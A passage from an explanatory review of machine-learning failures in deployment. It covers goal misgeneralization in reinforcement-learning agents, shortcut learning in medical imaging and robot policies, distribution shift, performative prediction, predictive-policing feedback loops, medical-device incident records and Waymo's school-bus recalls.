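
No general fix has emerged since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each known case has needed either its own fix or repeated, expensive consultation with an expert while the policy runs, and that nobody has shown a fix for one case to work for another. More data may not help either, because in one case the paper analyses, copying an input is the exact solution to the training problem.

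### What the CoinRun agent learned

Rewards can be as ambiguous as demonstrations. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues examined which of these the agent had learned. The agent's critic, which estimated future reward, gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

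The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the policy had learned to move right.

In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, so whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers intended.

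In a third game, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they did not need. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the goal of collecting keys may be easier to learn because agents find keys more often than they open chests.

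More varied training can help. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the test levels, without any reward information there.

### How many unusual cases training needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few unusual training levels may not be enough to stop a policy from learning a proxy goal. Suppose each level's total reward is between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the proxy require different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 unit of reward in each of those levels and none in the others, so it loses at most α on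 average. If training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, training can stop at the policy that pursues the proxy.

In one experiment, a simulated mouse had to find cheese, which was usually in the corner of a maze. After ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had cheese elsewhere. A version of the keys-and-chests game also needed about 10 per cent, while a third task needed only 1 per cent. The 2 per cent that greatly improved results in CoinRun is therefore not a safe general rule.

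An alternative is to train more often on levels with high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the training program selects more of those mazes. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner. The most advanced method, when given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

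A program usually has to estimate the best possible score. When the advanced method used the highest score seen as its estimate, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in the unusual levels, so the program underestimated the agent's regret there. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in unusual situations, and designers may not have thought about those situations.

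### Remedies for shortcuts in medical images

Developers who suspect a particular shortcut can remove its correlation with the label. Zech and colleagues did this by balancing the training data so that the Mount Sinai and NIH images had the same rate of pneumonia, which almost eliminated the gap in performance between those hospitals and Indiana. But the balanced model's AUROC in Indiana was 0.732, compared with 0.815 for a model trained on the much larger full set of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Discarding images to balance a dataset may therefore hurt performance more than removing the shortcut helps it.

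Another option is to add counterfactual examples, which are copies of an image that change only the suspected feature and keep the label. For example, training on X-rays with swapped side markers would make the markers useless for predicting COVID-19. This works only for features that someone has identified, and the X-rays in Zech and colleagues' study contained clues to which hospital they came from almost everywhere in the image.

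*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* automates part of the search for shortcuts, using classifiers that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of them can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset made by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

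A broader approach is to remove everything that identifies the hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports a test of this on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

Removing a hospital's signature from the data is worthwhile if the lost accuracy came from the shortcut. But hospitals may also differ in how ill their patients are or which patients other doctors refer to them, so removing the signature can also remove useful medical information. And if all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, a method that hides the source will also hide the disease.

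### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Large pretrained models still rely on shortcuts, although training on more data seems to help somewhat. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models for tissue images. All of them strongly encoded the medical centre an image came from, which was easier to predict from their internal representations than the type of cancer. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), predictions of the centre were 93 to 99 per cent accurate for all but one model.

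A later evaluation of 20 models, also described in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, found robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69), but none was fully robust. Standardising the colours of the tissue stains and correcting the models' representations for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy.

Two papers from 2026 reached similar conclusions. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* found that no model was uniformly robust. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* describes the same problem in models of brain activity. For example, when models are trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, their representations can be used to identify perfectly which dataset a recording came from.

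*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that a model may encode which hospital an image came from without using that information to make a diagnosis. Two findings suggest that these models do use it. In the 2025 test of ten models, when a model got the type of cancer wrong, it tended to confuse it with another type from the same hospital. In the 2026 robustness study, models whose representations depended more on biology than on the hospital lost less accuracy to shortcuts.

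Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on a collection of more than a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets.

In one experiment, π0, a widely used robot policy, was trained on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When it was given the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

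Xing and colleagues blame the way developers assemble robot data from separate collections, each with few scenes and tasks. They measure how strongly the relevant factors, such as the instruction, depend on irrelevant ones, such as the viewpoint. The measure is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally weighted collections that share no instructions and no viewpoints, it equals:

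4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety within the collections, calculated by adding the entropies, in bits, of the instructions and viewpoints in each one. If each collection has one instruction and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has eight equally common instructions and eight equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 3 bits, so C is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25.

Even then, the viewpoint reveals which collection a recording came from, and so which eight instructions are possible. To remove that clue, developers have to record the same instructions from both sets of viewpoints. When they can't collect new data, they can add altered copies of existing recordings to make the collections more varied and more alike. Xing and colleagues found that carefully chosen alterations reduced shortcuts in policies such as π0, in simulation and on real robots.

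## Deployment data that differ from training data

A model that learns a sound rule rather than a shortcut can still fail if conditions change after training. Organisations often buy predictive tools that a vendor built for a different population, and Liu and colleagues warn that the vendor's accuracy figures may then be a poor guide to the tool's performance. The effect of a change, and whether anyone can correct for it, depends on which part of the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

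### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability that a case has input x and outcome y. It can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The main types of shift differ in which of these factors changes:

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | Cold nights become more common |
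| Label shift | P(y), how common each outcome is | P(x given y) | Blight spreads, but sick plants look the same as before |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), what an input implies | Possibly P(x) | The thermometer drifts, so a reading of 22 now means 20 degrees |

Label shift usually changes P(y | x) too, but only as Bayes' theorem predicts, so it is possible to correct for it, whereas no such formula predicts the change under concept shift.

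Calibration drift is the clearest cause of concept shift in sensor data, because it changes what the same reading means. A new camera causes covariate shift if it only changes the mix of colours in the images, but concept shift if it gives healthy leaves the brownish tint that used to indicate blight. Missing readings can also cause concept shift. In hospital records, a missing blood test often means that no doctor was worried enough to order one. If a broken analyser starts to cause gaps as well, a missing result no longer implies a low risk.

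A change of season can alter both the weather and how common a disease is. A change of place often alters several things at once. Two wildlife cameras, for example, may differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and which animals pass by. Changes in practice, such as new criteria for diagnosing a disease, can give identical patients different labels.

### An alarm for a rarer disease

Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 60 per cent, meaning that it catches 60 per cent of people with a disease, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it stays silent for 90 per cent of people without it. If the disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes, the results for 10,000 people are:

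| | 5% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 300 | 60 |
| False alarms | 950 | 990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 24% | 5.7% |

The alarm works just as well as before on both sick and healthy people, but its positive predictive value falls by three-quarters. The number of alarms drops only from 1,250 to 1,050, so staff who just count alarms might not notice that the disease has become five times rarer.

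Under label shift, developers can correct predicted probabilities without retraining the model:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of disease / old odds of disease)

The odds that an alarm was correct were 300 to 950, or 0.316. The odds of having the disease fell from 1/19 to 1/99, so the odds that an alarm is correct are now 0.316 × 19/99 = 0.061, a probability of 5.7 per cent. This correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed. If the disease became rarer because severe cases disappeared, the remaining mild cases may be harder to detect, in which case 5.7 per cent would be too high.

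### Importance weighting

Training minimises the average loss over the training distribution P, but designers want a low average loss over the distribution in use, Q. The second average can be written in terms of the first:

Σ Q(x, y) × ℓ(x, y) = Σ P(x, y) × [Q(x, y) / P(x, y)] × ℓ(x, y)

Multiplying each training example's loss by the ratio in brackets, called the importance weight w, therefore gives the right average for the deployment data. The weight is Q(x)/P(x) under covariate shift, because P(y | x) cancels, and Q(y)/P(y) under label shift.

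Suppose 10 per cent of the nights in the greenhouse's training data had frost, but half of the nights will have frost when the model is in use. Frosty nights get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and mild nights get 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If the model's loss is 4 on frosty nights and 1 on mild ones, its unweighted average loss on the training data is 1.3. The weighted average is 0.1 × 5 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 1 ≈ 2.5, which is the average loss the growers should expect in use.

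The method fails if training included no frost, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. It is unreliable if frost was very rare. A common estimate is that n weighted examples are equivalent to about n divided by the average of w² unweighted examples. In the example above, 1,000 nights are equivalent to 360. If only one of the 1,000 nights had frost, that night would have a weight of 500, and the whole dataset would be equivalent to about four nights.

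Weighting by inputs alone or by outcomes alone does not correct for concept shift. If the thermometer has drifted, a model trained with more weight on some of the old nights still learns what the readings meant before the drift. Weights may also have little effect on a very flexible model, because a model that reaches zero loss on every training example minimises the weighted average loss whatever the weights are.

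### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals

The first wave of COVID-19 changed hospitals' patients within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19. They allowed at most one alert per patient per day:

| Weeks from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
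|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but alerts rose by 43 per cent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

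The researchers use "dataset shift" to mean a change in the mix of patients that makes a model less accurate. Alerts could have increased without this loss of accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen from 9 to 14 per cent with no additional alerts. The remaining patients were also sicker on average, and a model that works properly should give more alerts for sicker patients. The mix of inputs had clearly changed, but a given set of inputs may still have carried the same risk.

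The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot settle the question. The extra alerts were a burden either way. Even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed many of their sepsis responses for bacterial infections rather than a virus.

### Benchmarks of shift in the field

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. They trained standard models to minimise the average loss and compared their scores with and without the shift. Five of the datasets show the range:

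| Task | What differs in the test data | Score without shift | Score with shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in photographs | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detect tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Find heads of wheat in field images | Countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Complete computer code | Software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

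A model may score worse on data from a new setting simply because those data are harder. Wheat heads, for example, are difficult to tell apart where farmers grow wheat densely, so a model might score badly there even if it had trained on local images. For the wheat and land-use tasks, the researchers therefore kept the test data the same and added data from the new setting to the training set. The models then did much better, which shows that the shift between training and test data caused the gap in scores.

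Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops in performance, so the benchmark does not measure how often shift does harm. They left out several datasets where the drop was small, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations.

Newer models score higher on the same benchmark but still do worse at new cameras. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, a model pretrained on images and text, then fine-tuned in the ordinary way, scored 47.2 on animals at familiar cameras and 35.6 at new ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models on tabular data and found a performance gap under every type of shift and for every pretraining strategy. Models pretrained on real data scored highest, but their gap was no smaller. It averaged only about 0.02 in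 AUROC, however, so the loss from shift can be small.

### Shift in driving tests

The behaviour of everything around a system that acts can also shift between training and deployment. The evidence from driving in 2026 covers both predicting other cars' movements and controlling a car among them.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, trained models to predict where road users would go next, using about 45,000 recorded scenes. In one test, they held out the 15 per cent of scenes with the most background road users, which people had judged irrelevant to the main car's behaviour. They then removed those road users, which ideally should not affect predictions for the main car. On average, the main measures of prediction error were 20 to 26 per cent higher than on familiar scenes. When the scenes were instead split at random and nothing was removed, the errors rose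 by about 1 per cent or less. The test changed both the kind of scene and its contents, so it does not show how much each contributed. Predicted collisions became less common, perhaps because the scenes contained fewer road users.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies trained by self-play, in which one policy controls every car in the simulation and so practises only with drivers like itself. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, puts these policies among other kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and on how well the car keeps to its lane.

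The following are average scores out of 100 on 1,000 difficult scenes with a lot of interaction between cars:

| System controlling the car | Traffic from self-play | Simple rule-based traffic | Replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 |
| Hybrid of the two | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 |

The self-play policy scored 24 per cent lower among rule-based cars than among cars like itself. But the rule-based planner, which had no training partners to adapt to, scored 17 per cent lower, so much of the drop may reflect harder traffic. Replayed traffic is particularly hard because it follows a recording and does not react to the car.

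Collision rates are stronger evidence of overfitting. With the simpler of two rewards, the self-play policy caused almost no collisions among cars like itself. Its collision rate among rule-based cars was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of simulated experience, so more training among similar cars evidently did not teach the policy to drive among different ones. The gap was wider with the more complex reward.

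The hybrid uses the rule-based planner by default and switches to the self-play policy only when every path the planner proposes would fail. It scored highest in nearly all settings, but did no better than the self-play policy alone among very cautious drivers on the difficult scenes.

### Predictions that change outcomes

A system can also cause the shift itself. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the cost of the loan makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and define its performative risk as:

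PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if, on the data that result from its use, no other model has a lower loss. Retraining a stable model on those data therefore returns the same model. Stable and optimal models can differ because the test for stability compares all models on the same data, whereas the test for optimality compares each model on the data that its own use would produce.

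Their simplest example involves a biased coin, but it can also describe loans. Let x be 1 for applicants who look risky and −1 for those who look safe. The model predicts a default rate of 1/2 + θx, while the real rate is:

1/2 + μx + εθx

Here μ is the underlying difference between the groups and ε is the strength of the model's influence. If the bank currently uses a model with parameter θ, the best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ. The stable model is the one for which this equals θ, which gives:

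θ stable = μ / (1 − ε)

For squared error, the performative risk works out as 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ². When ε is below 1/2, this is lowest at:

θ optimal = μ / (1 − 2ε)

With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the results are:

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
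| Stable | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

If the bank starts with the first model and keeps retraining, θ rises from 0.20 to 0.25, 0.263 and 0.266, approaching the stable value. At that value the predictions match the outcomes, so the bank has no reason to suspect a problem, although its own interest rates have raised the risky group's default rate.

The optimal model exaggerates the risk but has a lower error because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. It is optimal only in prediction error, so a bank that wanted fewer risky borrowers to default would do better with a less accurate model.

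Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. With a strongly convex loss and suitable limits on how fast the loss and data can change, stable and optimal models are close. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In one, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Even so, most later research has looked for stable models, because finding optimal ones requires much stricter conditions, according to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025).

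### The predictive-policing loop

Some police forces use records of past crime to decide where to send officers, who then find crimes that go into the same records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with red balls for past crimes in area A and black balls for those in area B.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their one officer to the matching area.
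3. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mix.

Suppose an officer has the same chance of finding crime in either area. The police should then split their time equally, but the system may not learn this. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of visits to area A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Early luck determines where the police go, and they never collect enough evidence from the less-visited area to correct the imbalance.

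If a visit has a 10 per cent chance of producing a crime record in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B, the system eventually sends the officer to area B every day. To match the crime rates, the police should spend 11/21, or 52.4 per cent, of their time in area B. But even if they start with this split, area B will produce 54.8 per cent of new records on average, because it gets more visits and each visit is more likely to produce a record. The system uses these records to choose the next visits, so the imbalance keeps growing.

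The researchers also ran the urn model with crime data from Oakland, California, and estimates of drug use. They compared the two areas with the most recorded crime. The first should have received 56.7 per cent of visits, but the model converged on sending it 100 per cent. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop, because those reports do not depend on where officers go. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the researchers' formula gives the first area about 60 per cent, which is still too high.

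Their solution is to discard some records from the area that police visit more. If officers go to area A with probability p, the police keep each crime discovered there with probability 1 − p, and each one discovered in area B with probability p. The chances of adding a ball on a given day are then:

area A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

area B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

Here λ_A and λ_B are the chances of finding crime on a visit. The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both lines, so new records reflect the true ratio of crime rates. This is closely related to importance weighting, which keeps every record and weights it by one divided by the probability of a visit.

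In simulations, this change also brought the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing system, close to the right rates on average, although they remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, the records will still be biased. The correction also can't help if officers never visit an area, because there are no discoveries to keep.

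### Robust training compared with more varied data

Ordinary training can give good average results while doing badly on some groups. Across the five datasets in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the widely used method XGBoost had a mean score of 72.9 but scored only 46.0 on the worst group. Group-robust optimisation, or Group DRO, addresses this by changing the objective to:

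minimise over models: the highest average loss in any group

Training a model to do well on its worst-served group helps most when developers know which groups matter and have training data for each. In Koh and colleagues' task of detecting toxic comments, this method raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 56.0 to 70.0 per cent. But preparing a model for the worst-served place in the training data does not necessarily prepare it for a new one, and the method usually did worse than ordinary training when the test data came from entirely new places. It scored 23.9 on identifying animals at new cameras, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training, and its accuracy in detecting tumours at a new hospital was 68.4 per cent, compared with 70.3 per cent.

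Other methods train a model to produce similar internal features across settings. One of these, CORAL, raised the animal score slightly to 32.8 but reduced accuracy on tumours to 59.5 per cent. Results on PACS, a benchmark that mixes photographs with drawings, are similarly modest. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reproduces scores of 85.5 per cent for ordinary training, 86.2 for CORAL and 84.4 for Group DRO.

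A broader version of robust optimisation guards against every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) proves more favourable bounds on error under shift for these methods than for ordinary training. Designers must still choose the distance, which may be too small to include the real change or so large that it reduces accuracy by guarding against changes that never happen.

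Robust methods have a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust methods with 6 standard ones on simulated control tasks under 220 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew stronger.

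Domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction and gravity during training, was one of the most successful methods. The policy still maximises an ordinary reward, so this is plain training on more varied data. Combined with a standard algorithm, domain randomisation did best when physical properties changed or actions were delayed. Training a policy against an adversary that alters its sensor readings did best when the shift affected observations or actions.

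The strongest policies fell below half of their normal scores when several shifts occurred at once. The kind of disturbance also mattered more than its apparent size. A robot policy that put a battery into a computer mouse kept 95 per cent of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33 per cent when the camera image was blurred. Changing the brightness altered the images seven times as much as blurring them, but had almost no effect on performance.

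Making a policy robust to distribution shift also doesn't correct a misspecified objective. In a drawer-opening task, a policy trained with domain randomisation reached 99.6 per cent of the maximum performance but exceeded the limit on strain to the robot's joints in every episode. A method that also penalised uncertain safety outcomes performed equally well and stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes.

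For driving, Distelzweig and colleagues point to GigaFlow, a system that varies the reward during self-play so that the simulated cars drive in different styles. They describe the resulting policies as robust, but training them took 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Simulated variety also has limits, because a simulator's images and physics differ from real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) notes that models trained on synthetic images often do worse on real ones.

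For images, better pretraining seems to have helped more than robust fine-tuning. On recognizing animals at new cameras, ordinary training scored 31.0 in 2020 and 35.6 with a newer pretrained model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that the best robust method raised this by another 2.5 points, to 38.1. On classifying land use in the worst region, the newer model added 7.9 points and the best robust method another 2.6. The newer model also has a different architecture, so more varied data may not explain all of its gain.

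Developers can also adapt a model to the place where people will use it. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, fine-tuned an openly available wildlife model for the United Kingdom and tested it on 20,212 images from a citizen-science project. It was 88.8 per cent accurate, compared with 56.5 and 59.0 per cent for two general models. Most of this advantage came from more specific labels, since one general model has only the label "squirrel" for both red and grey squirrels. When Fergus judged the models on the broader categories of that general model, the general model scored 91.4 per cent and the fine-tuned one 88.8.

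The general model had a newer base, so Fergus applied the same fine-tuning to that base without adding data. Accuracy on the specific labels rose to 90.6 per cent, and the gap on broader categories narrowed to 0.8 points. Local data were still useful for distinctions that matter in the UK. Training on only a tenth of the full set, about 4,270 cropped images, gave similar accuracy on the new images and took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

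## Which failures have mattered most in deployed systems

How much a failure matters in practice depends on how often it occurs, how much harm it does each time, how long it goes unseen and how hard it is to undo. The first three multiply together:

total harm = decisions per day × share that fail × harm per failure × days until the failure stops

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day. One fault affects one decision in 10,000 and costs $5,000 each time, but staff fix it within a day, so it costs $5,000 in total. Another affects one decision in 20 and costs only $10 each time, but nobody notices it for three years, so it costs about $5.5 million. Both faults cost $5,000 a day, so the difference in total cost comes entirely from how long they last.

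The last test has two parts, how easily the system can be replaced and how easily the harm it did can be repaired, because replacing a system is usually much easier. For example, a hospital that switches off a faulty model in an afternoon still cannot give patients the care they missed while it was running.

### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database, called MAUDE, of reported deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. As PSNet's *More than algorithms* (2023) describes, David Lyell and colleagues used it to study devices that rely on machine learning. They examined 266 reports from 2015 to 2021, of which 16 per cent described actual harm and 66 per cent a hazard that could have caused harm. The problems divide roughly as follows:

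| Source of the problem | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Data going into the device | 82% |
| Other device problems, including errors by the algorithm | about 11% |
| How people used the device | 7% |

The middle figure is what remains if the categories do not overlap.

Problems with how devices were used were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the devices themselves. These figures imply that roughly 55 per cent of use problems harmed someone, compared with 13 per cent of device problems. Device problems still account for about three-quarters of the reports of harm because they were much more common.

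In Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, Lyell observes that most attention had gone to algorithms and biased training data, based on theory or simulation. The reports describe more ordinary problems. In one example from the article, people had heart attacks while their over-the-counter heart monitors indicated a normal rhythm, and some of them delayed seeking help. The monitors could not detect heart attacks, and their makers did not offer them for that purpose. The readings may well have been accurate measures of rhythm, but users took them as a sign of whether they were having a heart attack, and no change to the training objective would have prevented that mistake.

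The 82 per cent figure supports the view that measurement causes a lot of trouble, but it is not an estimate of how often distribution shift causes problems. A problem with input data could be a poor image or a failing sensor, and neither necessarily means that the patients or the hospital differed from those in the training data.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 devices. They say that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of the reports. In their table, the four most-reported product types account for only 82 per cent, but the reports are still highly concentrated, with two types accounting for 63 per cent.

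One of the two products identifies microbes by comparing test results with a library of known profiles. Most of its reports concern wrong identifications, many of which seem to stem from limits in the library. The other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone, and its reports mainly concern incorrect readings. A different pair of products could have given a very different picture of how medical AI fails.

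According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, a study led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University found 182 recall events involving 60 of the 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

### What incident records cannot show

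None of these counts gives a failure rate, because nobody records how often people use each device without trouble. A device with 300 reports may be worse than one with three, but it may also be more widely used, or its manufacturer may be more conscientious about reporting problems. Babic and colleagues raise this last possibility about the two products at the top of their list.

All 943 reports also omit the location of the event, and almost a third omit its date, the details an investigator would most need. Without a location, nobody can check whether a device did worse among patients unlike those it was trained on. The database classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths, and Babic and colleagues argue that distribution shift and bias against particular groups do not fit its malfunction category. Even the death category is unreliable, because both deaths it contained were reported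 as unrelated to the device.

More detailed codes do not solve this. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts device problems into 27 broad categories, one of which covers all software, whether hand-coded or trained. That category could include both a biased label and a program crash.

The AI Incident Database, a general collection of AI incidents, gathers cases from public sources, mostly news reports. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, note that a system's purpose is nearly always known, but outsiders seldom know the exact technical cause of an incident, so experts usually have to infer it. Their taxonomy separates known causes from potential ones. A chart of causes drawn from such a database is therefore partly a record of what experts think likely.

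The largest gap is in failures that nobody experiences as an incident. For example, a patient whom a biased score never selects for extra care sees nothing to report. Obermeyer and colleagues could find such a bias only because they had unusual access to records. Incident counts therefore understate the failures that last longest, which, by the formula above, may do the most harm.

### Waymo cars and school buses

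Road incidents often leave better evidence, because cameras record them and US law requires manufacturers to describe the defect when they recall vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has filed several recalls that show how hard it can be to trace a failure to one part of the system.

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the 2025–26 school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would fix the problem.

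Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety. The failure took four steps:

1. The software had a feature that stopped cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users.
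3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The older feature did not cause this behaviour until the predictions changed. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

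The fault resembles a reward with a wrong weight, since the software prioritized clearing the way over staying still. But it is unclear from the filing whether engineers wrote that priority as a rule or training produced it, and the filing does not mention a reward function. The evidence supports a conflict between two requirements, triggered by a change in prediction, but is not enough to establish reward misspecification.

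On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

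School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates this in its headline. The assistant's wrong answer is an established part of the sequence of events, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It could still find fault with the software for requiring human input, with the picture the assistant saw, or with a procedure that allowed the car to proceed on one mistaken answer.

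In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

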